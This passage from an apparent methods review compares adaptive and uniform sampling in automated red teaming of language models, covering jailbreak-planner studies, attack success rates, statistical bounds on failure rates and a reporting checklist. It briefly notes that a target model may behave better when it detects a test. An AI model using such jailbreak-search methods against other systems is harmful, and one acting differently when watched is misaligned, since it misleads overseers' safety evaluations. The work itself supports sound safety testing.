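On Mistral, the frozen policy did almost as well as one trained on Mistral. On Llama 3 70B, it did much better than random combination but far worse than the policy with direct feedback. The comparison is rough because the frozen policies had already trained for 10,000 trials, while the others started untrained and their averages include their early learning. Still, it suggests that much of what a policy learns applies to language models in general, and that the value of new feedback depends on how much the new target differs from the old one.

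### A small gain in score and a large gain in discoveries

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-replicated comparison. A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions, and a robot can use these predictions to plan. Shi and colleagues searched for situations in which the predictions are badly wrong. Their main search space contains 12,016 starting positions for a task in which a robot pushes a block to a goal. Each query evaluates one starting position on eight random seeds and scores it by the average of the four largest prediction errors.

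They compared random search with two adaptive policies. One is a standard form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and queries positions that look either promising or uncertain. The other is their own method, BasinLens, which also tries changing one coordinate at a time in the best positions found so far. Each policy had 64 runs, and runs with the same seed began with the same three positions. These are the results after 64 queries:

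| | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 1.512 | 1.547 | 1.572 |
| Runs that reached 1.55 | 35.9% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Runs that reached 1.60 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Runs that reached 1.62 | 7.8% | 28.1% | 32.8% |

BasinLens raised the average best score by only 4% over random search, but it reached 1.60 five times as often. Random search's best scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08 between runs, so 1.60 is just over one standard deviation above their average. Few random search runs score that high, and a small upward shift in the scores would bring many more of them to 1.60. If each method's scores followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, about 14% of random search runs and 38% of BasinLens runs would reach 1.60. The real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and the observed gap is wider.

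The ratio also depends on the threshold. BasinLens succeeded twice as often as random search at 1.55 and five times as often at 1.60. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the results could therefore make the same method's advantage look small or large. Shi and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance and also averaged the success rates over 16 thresholds from 1.50 to 1.65. The averages were 25.5% for random search, 47.4% for Bayesian optimisation and 57.2% for BasinLens.

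A threshold is the right measure when crossing it has consequences. If an error of 1.60 were enough to make a robot choose a dangerous action, a position that scores 1.59 would be of little use, and the fivefold difference would be the result to report. The same is true when a release rule blocks any model with a failure above a set severity. Shi and colleagues do not link 1.60 to any such consequence, so the average scores deserve equal attention. In ordinary red teaming, a judge that returns only "failed" or "did not fail" has already applied a threshold.

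Random search reached 1.60 in 10.9% of runs of 64 queries, which suggests that about 22 of the 12,016 positions score that high. It would then need about 440 queries to match the 54.7% success rate that BasinLens achieved with 64. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on seven successful random runs.

This is good evidence for a discovery advantage. At 1.60, BasinLens beats random search by 44 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 60. Bayesian optimisation also clearly beats random search, by about 30 points. The evidence that BasinLens improves on Bayesian optimisation is weaker. The difference in average best scores is significant (p = 0.003), but the difference at 1.60 is not (p = 0.06).

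The advantage took time to develop. After 16 queries, Bayesian optimisation had an average best score of 1.370 and random search had 1.368. It also depended on the failures being rare. On a grid of 431 positions, Shi and colleagues counted a run as successful if it found any of the top 5%. Random search succeeded in 82.8% of runs of 32 queries, slightly more than Bayesian optimisation (80.1%) and BasinLens (80.3%). A random sample of 32 positions will usually include at least one from the top 5%.

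### One simulation per planner

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, had a much smaller search space. Their system has seven attack strategies, and a planner chooses which to use in the next conversation with the target. The control is a round-robin. The three adaptive planners are standard bandit methods:

- Epsilon-greedy uses the most successful strategy so far but picks at random 30% of the time.
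- UCB adds a bonus to the success rate of strategies it has tried less often.
- Thompson sampling works as in the airline study, but without impact scores.

Every simulation started with 200 probing conversations in round-robin order, followed by 200 "tournament" conversations chosen by the planner. Only the tournament conversations counted towards the success rate:

| Target | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
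|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

The 78.0% for round-robin on Llama appears to be an error. The successes that Horal and colleagues list for each strategy add up to 164 out of 200, or 82%, rather than the printed 156. At 82%, the best adaptive planner leads by 3 points (95% interval about −4 to 10). Even at 78%, the interval for the 7-point lead would include zero. On Nova Pro, UCB leads by 7.5 points and the interval only just excludes zero, which is weak evidence because UCB was the best of three planners.

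The results on Claude are much stronger. The adaptive planners lead by 28 to 41.5 points, and the interval for the smallest lead is about 19 to 37 points. The intervals treat conversations as independent, which they aren't in an adaptive run, and each planner had only one simulation per target. A lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because three different planners all led. But one simulation each isn't enough to rank the planners, since epsilon-greedy may have settled on a weaker strategy by chance.

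The room for improvement over uniform sampling explains at least part of the difference between targets. On Llama, six of the seven strategies succeeded in 79% to 93% of round-robin conversations, so choosing among them could not add much. On Claude, the average was only 29%, and in separate tests one strategy succeeded 31.5% of the time and another 58% to 66%.

The budget should also include the 200 probing conversations. If their successes count, and round-robin succeeds at the same 29% rate in both halves, then in 400 conversations on Claude, round-robin finds 116 successes and Thompson sampling finds 199. The difference is still 83, but the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.7. These totals count every success, including repeats, and on Llama, epsilon-greedy used the same strategy in 147 of its 200 conversations.

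The system was also used in a real competition, where its overall success rate rose from 27.8% in one tournament to 34.9% in the next, after Horal and colleagues added the adaptive planner and three attack strategies. Because both were added and there was no round-robin arm, the rise is weak evidence that the planner helped.

### Discoveries judged by the repaired model

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare uniform and adaptive sampling by how safe a model becomes after training on the failures each method found. Both methods sample combinations of a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. A language model turns each combination into a prompt for the target, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

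The adaptive arm samples uniformly for 500 rounds. After that, each success raises the weights of the components used and of their categories. A successful persona, for example, makes similar personas more likely in later prompts. Liang and colleagues then used the target's failures to retrain both the target and its reward model, which scores responses during training.

| Share of responses judged safe | After uniform sampling | After adaptive sampling |
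|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Both are standard sets of harmful requests. The share of unsafe responses fell from 9% to 3% on the first and from 12% to 5% on the second. The model's score on a general knowledge test was 0.56 in both cases.

This result doesn't show that the adaptive policy found more failures than uniform sampling, because Liang and colleagues report neither what they matched between the arms nor how many failures uniform sampling found. By default, their search stops after 4,000 failures or 15,000 attempts. The adaptive arm found failures in 63.5% of attempts, so it would have needed about 6,300 attempts to reach 4,000. If uniform sampling also reached 4,000, both arms trained on the same number of failures, and the adaptive arm's failures were more useful for training. If it didn't, the adaptive arm may have won because it had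 more training data.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the adaptive policy won only because it found more failures. After training on only 2,000 adaptively found failures, the model scored 0.91 on HarmBench, still above the 0.88 for uniform sampling. If the uniform arm had at least 2,000 failures to train on, the adaptive failures were more useful per example. But the study reports no repeats, and a difference of 0.03 could come from variation between training runs.

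### What the winning cases have in common

| Study | Matched resource | Runs per arm on each target | Evidence for a discovery advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* | Trials | No repeats reported | Strong for hits, weaker for distinct requests |
| *GPT-Red*, sequential against independent | Target queries | Not stated | Positive and growing, but without figures |
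| Shi and colleagues | Queries | 64 | Strong for rare, severe failures |
| Horal and colleagues | Conversations | 1 | Clear on one of three targets |
| Liang and colleagues | Not stated | No repeats reported | Indirect |

Adaptive policies won most clearly where the non-adaptive arm missed many of the possible hits. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* is an example, on all three of its targets. The aggressive policy had 2.3 times as many hits as random combination on the target where random combination succeeded 25% of the time, 3.0 times as many where it succeeded 18% of the time, and 5.1 times as many where it succeeded 9% of the time. The absolute gap was similar on all three.

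Most of the search spaces are also large and structured, so one result helps predict many untried cases. Similar requests tend to succeed together, as do nearby starting positions, and a refusal can help the policy choose a better next attempt. The planners of Horal and colleagues are an exception, because they had only seven strategies and could try each one many times. In all of these studies, the feedback measured the outcome of interest or something close to it. In the smart-contract study, by contrast, several policies used code coverage as feedback, which did not predict new detections.

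Most of the studies in which adaptive policies won scored them by the number of hits, the single best result, or whether each problem had at least one success. None measured how many distinct failures each arm found after grouping by cause, which is a harder test for an adaptive policy. The closest measure was the count of distinct requests, on which the most aggressive policy lost most of its lead.

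This pattern rests on five studies, all by the developers of the adaptive policies tested, who have little reason to publish a policy that lost. Adaptive policies can also lose in large, structured spaces. On a maze task, Shi and colleagues found that a policy similar to Bayesian optimisation did worse than random search at all four budgets from 4 to 32 queries, over 128 paired runs. They compared several kinds of search space, but the world model, task and error measure changed along with the space, so we can't tell even from their results which condition made the difference.

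## Reporting a negative result and limiting the claim

A comparison with uniform sampling can end in four ways, and for each the report needs to state what the study tested and what size of effect the results exclude. Suppose a team compares a Thompson sampling policy with a shuffled round-robin over 50 risk categories. Each run has 2,000 queries, and the team counts the distinct failures that pass a blind audit. The team decided in advance that an advantage of fewer than 5 failures would not justify the policy. The standard deviation between runs is 7 failures in both arms. Each arm has 30 runs unless stated otherwise.

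### Wording the four outcomes

If the adaptive arm wins:

> Over 50 risk categories in Model X (November version), Thompson sampling found 11.8 more distinct failures per 2,000-query run than round-robin did. The 95% interval is 8.2 to 15.4, entirely above our margin of 5.

The model version matters because providers update hosted models. The conclusion attributes the result to the policy rather than to feedback, because attributing it to feedback would have required both arms to start with the same prior knowledge.

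If the arms are equivalent:

> Thompson sampling and round-robin found similar numbers of distinct failures in Model X (November version) across 50 risk categories. The difference was 0.6 per run of 2,000 queries, with a 90% interval of −2.4 to 3.6. The interval excludes a difference of 5 or more in either direction.

If the adaptive arm loses:

> This version of Thompson sampling found 7.4 fewer distinct failures in Model X (November version) than round-robin did, over 50 risk categories and 2,000 queries per run. The 95% interval is 3.8 to 11.0 fewer, which excludes any advantage for this version in this setting.

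Readers of the third conclusion will wonder about bugs, so it needs a sentence on what the team checked.

The fourth case had only five runs per arm:

> Over 50 risk categories, Thompson sampling found 2.0 more distinct failures per 2,000-query run than round-robin did in Model X (November version). The 95% interval is −8.2 to 12.2. We can exclude only advantages above 12.2, so the comparison is inconclusive.

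The inconclusive study had a larger observed advantage than the equivalent one (2.0 against 0.6), but it supports a much weaker conclusion.

### What a negative result removes

If adaptive red teaming ties with or loses to uniform sampling at equal budget, the experiment doesn't support the claim that feedback helped this policy find more failures. Every reproducible failure still needs fixing, whichever arm found it.

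The search space and the generator may also be valuable. Suppose the team's old checklist found 8 distinct failures with the same budget, and the new adaptive and uniform arms each found 40. The new prompts and categories then account for the whole gain of 32, and the team should keep them and drop the adaptive policy.

Adaptive sampling could also still beat uniform sampling at other budgets. The lead that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury measured changed greatly with the number of trials. Even in *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing*, one of the losing policies was ahead by less than one contract at 1,600 executions per contract.

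### Real attackers adapt

A tie between an adaptive policy and uniform sampling is evidence about the policy that the team tested, not about adaptive attackers in general. A policy that picks risk categories by counting hits works very differently from a person who reads each refusal and thinks about it, and that person might find 100 failures where both arms found 40. Some security teams will object that the comparison doesn't matter because real attackers learn from refusals and try again. Defenders do have to plan for such attackers, but if anything, a tie suggests that the policy is a poor stand-in for a skilled attacker and that the team needs a better stand-in before it can judge the target's safety.

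*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, shows why hit rates are a poor guide to this kind of safety. For an automated search, it reports the hit rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Because the search deliberately explores many unproductive paths, the developer treats the hit rate as a measure of how often attacks succeed, not of whether the model can be broken. Outside biology and chemistry, attempts rarely succeeded, yet the search found a working attack in most scenarios.

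The second number also needs a uniform control, because enough independent attempts can break most scenarios without any adaptation. The target is vulnerable whether attacks succeed through repetition or adaptation, but the defenses differ. A limit on repeated requests would help against an attacker who relies on many attempts, but might do little against one who needs only a few well-chosen ones.

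### A limited claim and a ceiling

Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, tested whether harmful requests get past language models more easily in Chinese regional and classical varieties. Requests in English, or simply translated, succeeded at most 8% of the time. When an adaptive search chose among prompt-writing strategies, 98% to 100% succeeded, both in standard Mandarin and in the other varieties. Xu concluded that the language itself was neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak.

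The rest of the gap may not be due to adaptive search, because the simple requests had one attempt and no strategies, while the search had strategies, feedback and up to 25 queries. Xu therefore planned a control that samples the same strategies without feedback, also with 25 queries, for six combinations of language variety and target. Only one combination was finished, and in it non-adaptive sampling succeeded on all 33 requests.

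Xu calls this result preliminary, limits the claim about adaptive search, and attributes the high success rates to both the set of strategies and the method of choosing among them. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. With 33 successes out of 33, the lower 95% bound on the success rate is 91%, so feedback can't have been necessary for most requests in that combination. The other five combinations could still differ.

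The result also can't show that feedback was useless, because both methods had reached the ceiling. Suppose independent attempts succeed 30% of the time with one method and 60% with another:

| Query limit | Weaker method | Stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |
| 25 | 99.99% | 100% |

The stronger method is twice as good per attempt, but at 25 queries no study of ordinary size could tell them apart. Xu's comparisons between versions of the adaptive search had the same problem. Xu's test counts only requests on which two versions gave different results, and no pair differed on more than one request. Reaching p < 0.05 requires at least six such requests, all favoring the same version. Xu rightly describes the result as "constrained by ceiling saturation" and doesn't treat it as evidence that the versions are equal.

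Another experiment replaced the culturally specific strategies with generic ones. The search then needed only 1.24 to 1.54 queries per request on average. Since it worked with five candidates at a time, most successes probably came before feedback could influence the search.

A study that hits the ceiling can still compare the number of queries to the first success. In Xu's main experiment, that number ranged from 2.6 to 5.8 across varieties and targets, although every request succeeded. A study at the ceiling can also lower the query limit, use harder requests or apply a stricter standard of success. Xu's success rate was about 89% instead of 100% under a second judge, so whether a study hits the ceiling may depend on the judge. The comparison also can't distinguish the two arms at a floor, where neither has any successes.

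### Estimating the failure rate from the uniform arm

A uniform arm is useful even without the comparison, because it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the target fails on the stated sampling distribution. If 6 of 300 independent draws fail, the estimate is 2%.

If none of the 300 fail, the true rate may still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the rate p at which 300 clean draws would happen only 5% of the time:

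(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If no draws fail, 3 divided by the number of draws gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The same bound works for a round-robin with equal numbers of queries per unit, because variation in failure rates across units only makes seeing no failures less likely at a given average rate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write that "zero is not a rate". They studied a language model that sometimes writes an insecure comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand samples typically contained no failures, either before or after training meant to fix the problem. The upper bound on the failure rate was therefore 0.15% for both versions, so they needed a few hundred thousand samples to show that the training had worked.

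The bound applies only to the distribution the team sampled from. Users may send very different requests, and a clean result doesn't bound failures on those requests unless something links the two distributions. The bound also assumes independent draws. For prompts that share templates, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

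### Why adaptive hit rates need weighting

The adaptive arm's raw hit rate can't replace the uniform arm's estimate, because it also depends on where the policy sent its queries.

Looking at each category separately doesn't solve the problem, because the observed failure rates tend to be too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved this for a broad class of policies that favor options with good results so far. Suppose two categories both have a true failure rate of 20%. A policy queries each once, then sends a third query to whichever produced more failures, with ties going to the first. The average observed failure rates are 18.4% for the first category and 13.6% for the second. A category whose early rate is low by chance is less likely to be queried again, so its rate tends to stay low, while one whose early rate is high by chance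 gets more queries, which pull its rate back toward the true value.

Weighting by selection probability can correct this. If K is the number of units, N the number of queries, y_t is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability with which the policy chose that unit at query t, then an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate is:

(1/N) Σ y_t / (K × p_t)

Hits count for less in favored units and more in neglected ones, which usually makes the estimate noisier. The table uses the earlier example of 50 categories, where one fails 20% of the time and the others each fail 1% of the time, so the true average is 1.38%. For simplicity, the probabilities stay fixed for all 1,000 queries.

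| Chance of choosing the worst category | Chance of choosing each other category | Expected hits | Standard error of the estimated rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (uniform) | 2% | 14 | 0.37 |
| 51% | 1% | 107 | 0.44 |
| 90.2% | 0.2% | 181 | 0.99 |

The middle row is a good tradeoff, with almost eight times as many hits as uniform sampling and only a slightly worse estimate. In the bottom row, the standard error is more than two thirds of the rate, because each hit in a neglected category counts ten times and the estimate depends on whether a few such hits happen to occur.

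Weighting works only if every unit always has some chance of selection and the log records that chance. A policy that always takes the top-ranked unit fails the first condition. Thompson sampling usually meets it but doesn't calculate the selection probabilities, so the team has to approximate them by repeating the policy's random draw many times at each step. Reichherzer and colleagues found another problem with a related method, which samples from an altered model that fails more often and then reweights the results. The method's estimates were sometimes far off when failures took several forms and the altered model didn't reproduce all of them.

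### The trade-off between finding and estimating

Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, ask when adaptive sampling estimates averages better than uniform sampling does. Options with more variable results need more samples, and the best share for each is proportional to its standard deviation σᵢ. With K options and N samples, the total squared error is:

Uniform: (K/N) × Σ σᵢ²

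Best allocation: (1/N) × (Σ σᵢ)²

Compared with uniform sampling, the best allocation reduces the error by 43% for four options with standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 5, but by only 2% for 3, 3, 3 and 4. An adaptive policy has to estimate the standard deviations from early samples, and it can do worse than uniform sampling if it uses too few. In a simulation of the first case with 500 samples, estimating them from only 8 samples more than doubled the error relative to uniform sampling, while using 28 cut it by 32%.

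For a category with failure rate p, the standard deviation of a hit-or-miss result is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 when p is 20% and 0.10 when p is 1%. In the 50-category example, the best allocation for estimating the average failure rate therefore puts about 8% of the queries in the worst category. The best allocation for collecting hits puts all of them there, so no single allocation is best for both.

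Lin and colleagues also measured the trade-off by resampling performance ratings of 1,330 interns, each in one of five versions of a remote program, to simulate future experiments. Uniform assignment estimated the five average ratings most accurately but put the most people in the weaker versions. The adaptive policies were somewhat less accurate but put fewer people in those versions. In red teaming, the corresponding drawback of uniform sampling is missed hits.

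### When a run finds nothing

"Adaptive testing found no additional failures" could mean that both arms found 40 failures or that both found none. In the first case, the target is clearly unsafe and the policy added nothing. In the second, the target may be safe, and the comparison reveals little about the policy because both counts are zero. A write-up should therefore give both counts before the difference.

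How much a clean run should reassure anyone depends on what the same procedure would have found in an unsafe model. Kaur supposes that each independent trial finds harm with probability q₁ if the model is unsafe and q₀ if it is acceptable. The evidence from n clean trials, in bits, is then:

n × |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Each bit of evidence from a clean result halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model produces harm on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, 520 clean prompts provide 0.38 bits. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%. If an adaptive campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean campaign provides 3.17 bits, which lowers the probability from 50% to 10%.

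Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them, and other rates reverse the ranking. A clean run of the same 520 prompts carries 3.78 bits if the rates to be told apart are 1% and 0.5%. If an adaptive campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result carries only 0.58 bits. A wide gap between the two rates makes a clean run informative, and a high attack success rate alone doesn't ensure that gap.

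A campaign counts as one trial however many queries it contains, just as each run counts as one trial when researchers compare two arms. A team that runs one campaign of 100 queries and enters 100 in the formula would claim 317 bits instead of 3.17.

Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, such as a model the team knows is unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that the team has other reasons to consider acceptable. The formula will also overstate the evidence if the target behaves better when it detects a test and the control doesn't.

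### Unreported ties

If researchers publish only the comparisons that adaptive policies win, the published advantages will be too large. Suppose a policy's true advantage is 1 distinct failure, and many teams test it with five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 7. An observed advantage has to be about 10 to be statistically significant. Only a few percent of the teams will observe one that large, but if only those teams publish, the literature will show an advantage of 10 or more.

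Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens in red teaming, but a review from a neighboring field gives an idea of how common it can be. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Of 82 papers that compared speed with a standard method, 76 reported that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. Of the 76, 60 had used a weak baseline, either a slow method or one set to be far more accurate than necessary. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results with stronger baselines, and the baseline did better in seven. They chose mostly highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

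Red teams that rely on a record like this will pay for attacker models, extra tokens and engineering time without knowing whether a shuffled list would have done as well. They may also stop running the list, which they would need to make the comparison.

Negative results deserve some suspicion, because a badly designed or untuned policy can easily tie with uniform sampling. A report of a tie should therefore include evidence that the policy could have won. A team can plant failures in a test environment so that early results predict later ones, and check that its policy beats uniform sampling there. A tie on the real target then means more, because the policy has worked where there was something to learn.

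Researchers also lack places to publish negative results. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning should embrace such results, notes that a journal devoted to them had seen little activity in recent years. *Position* (2025) proposes a conference track for refutations and critiques of earlier work. Red teams can already report negative results by listing the policies that tied or lost in the same table as the winning one, whether in a paper or a developer's safety report.

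### A reporting checklist

Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures by AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. Most of the items below are equally basic, and a team should have them on file when the test ends.

1. Which of the four outcomes occurred, with the difference, its interval, and the margin the team fixed beforehand.
2. The policy and its settings, any prior knowledge it started with, the search space and sampling unit, and the version of the target.
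3. The budget in its main unit, and what each arm used of other resources, including training and tuning.
4. The measure, the judge, and the share of each arm's discoveries that people confirmed.
5. The number of runs per arm and every change to the plan.
6. The count for each arm as well as the difference, and whether either was near the ceiling or the floor.
7. The failure rate in the uniform arm, or its upper bound if there were no failures, with the sampling distribution and the number of independent draws.
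8. For a run that found nothing, what counted as one trial and how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to fail.
9. For a tie or a loss, what the team checked for bugs, how much room there was to improve on uniform sampling, and whether the policy wins on planted failures.
10. A log with one line per query that gives the unit, its selection probability, the verdict and the cost. The log can leave out the prompts and responses if they are dangerous, as Xu did.

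### Reserving a share for uniform draws

Most red teams won't run a full comparison every time they test a model. A less demanding option is to reserve a fixed share of every adaptive campaign for uniform draws. In a campaign of 3,000 queries, a 10% share provides 300 draws, enough for the 1% bound above if none of them produces a failure. If the adaptive policy hits on 10% of its queries and uniform sampling on 2%, the reserve lowers the expected total from 300 hits to 276.

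Tax authorities have done something similar for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, alongside audits aimed at suspicious returns. In tests on past audits, always choosing the most suspicious returns brought in plenty of revenue but badly distorted the estimate. Making even a small share of the audits random greatly reduced the distortion. Critics object to random audits because they burden people who paid what they owed, but random sampling in red teaming uses up only queries.

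The share of uniform draws can shrink as the campaign grows. One rule that Lin and colleagues propose draws uniformly at query t with probability t^(−1/3) and otherwise follows an ordinary adaptive policy. This gives about 150 uniform draws in the first 1,000 queries (15%) and about 700 in the first 10,000 (7%). A fixed share is easier to explain, and it keeps checking neglected categories at the same pace if the provider changes the target partway through.

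The reserved draws also give a running check on the policy. If the policy's hit rate stays close to that of the reserved draws, it isn't directing queries any better than chance. Counts of distinct failures are harder to compare, because 2,700 adaptive queries will usually find more of them than 300 uniform ones even if feedback is worthless. A rough comparison can use the policy's first 300 queries, provided that the policy hasn't yet learned from the reserved draws. Claiming an advantage in distinct failures still requires running both arms separately with the same budget.
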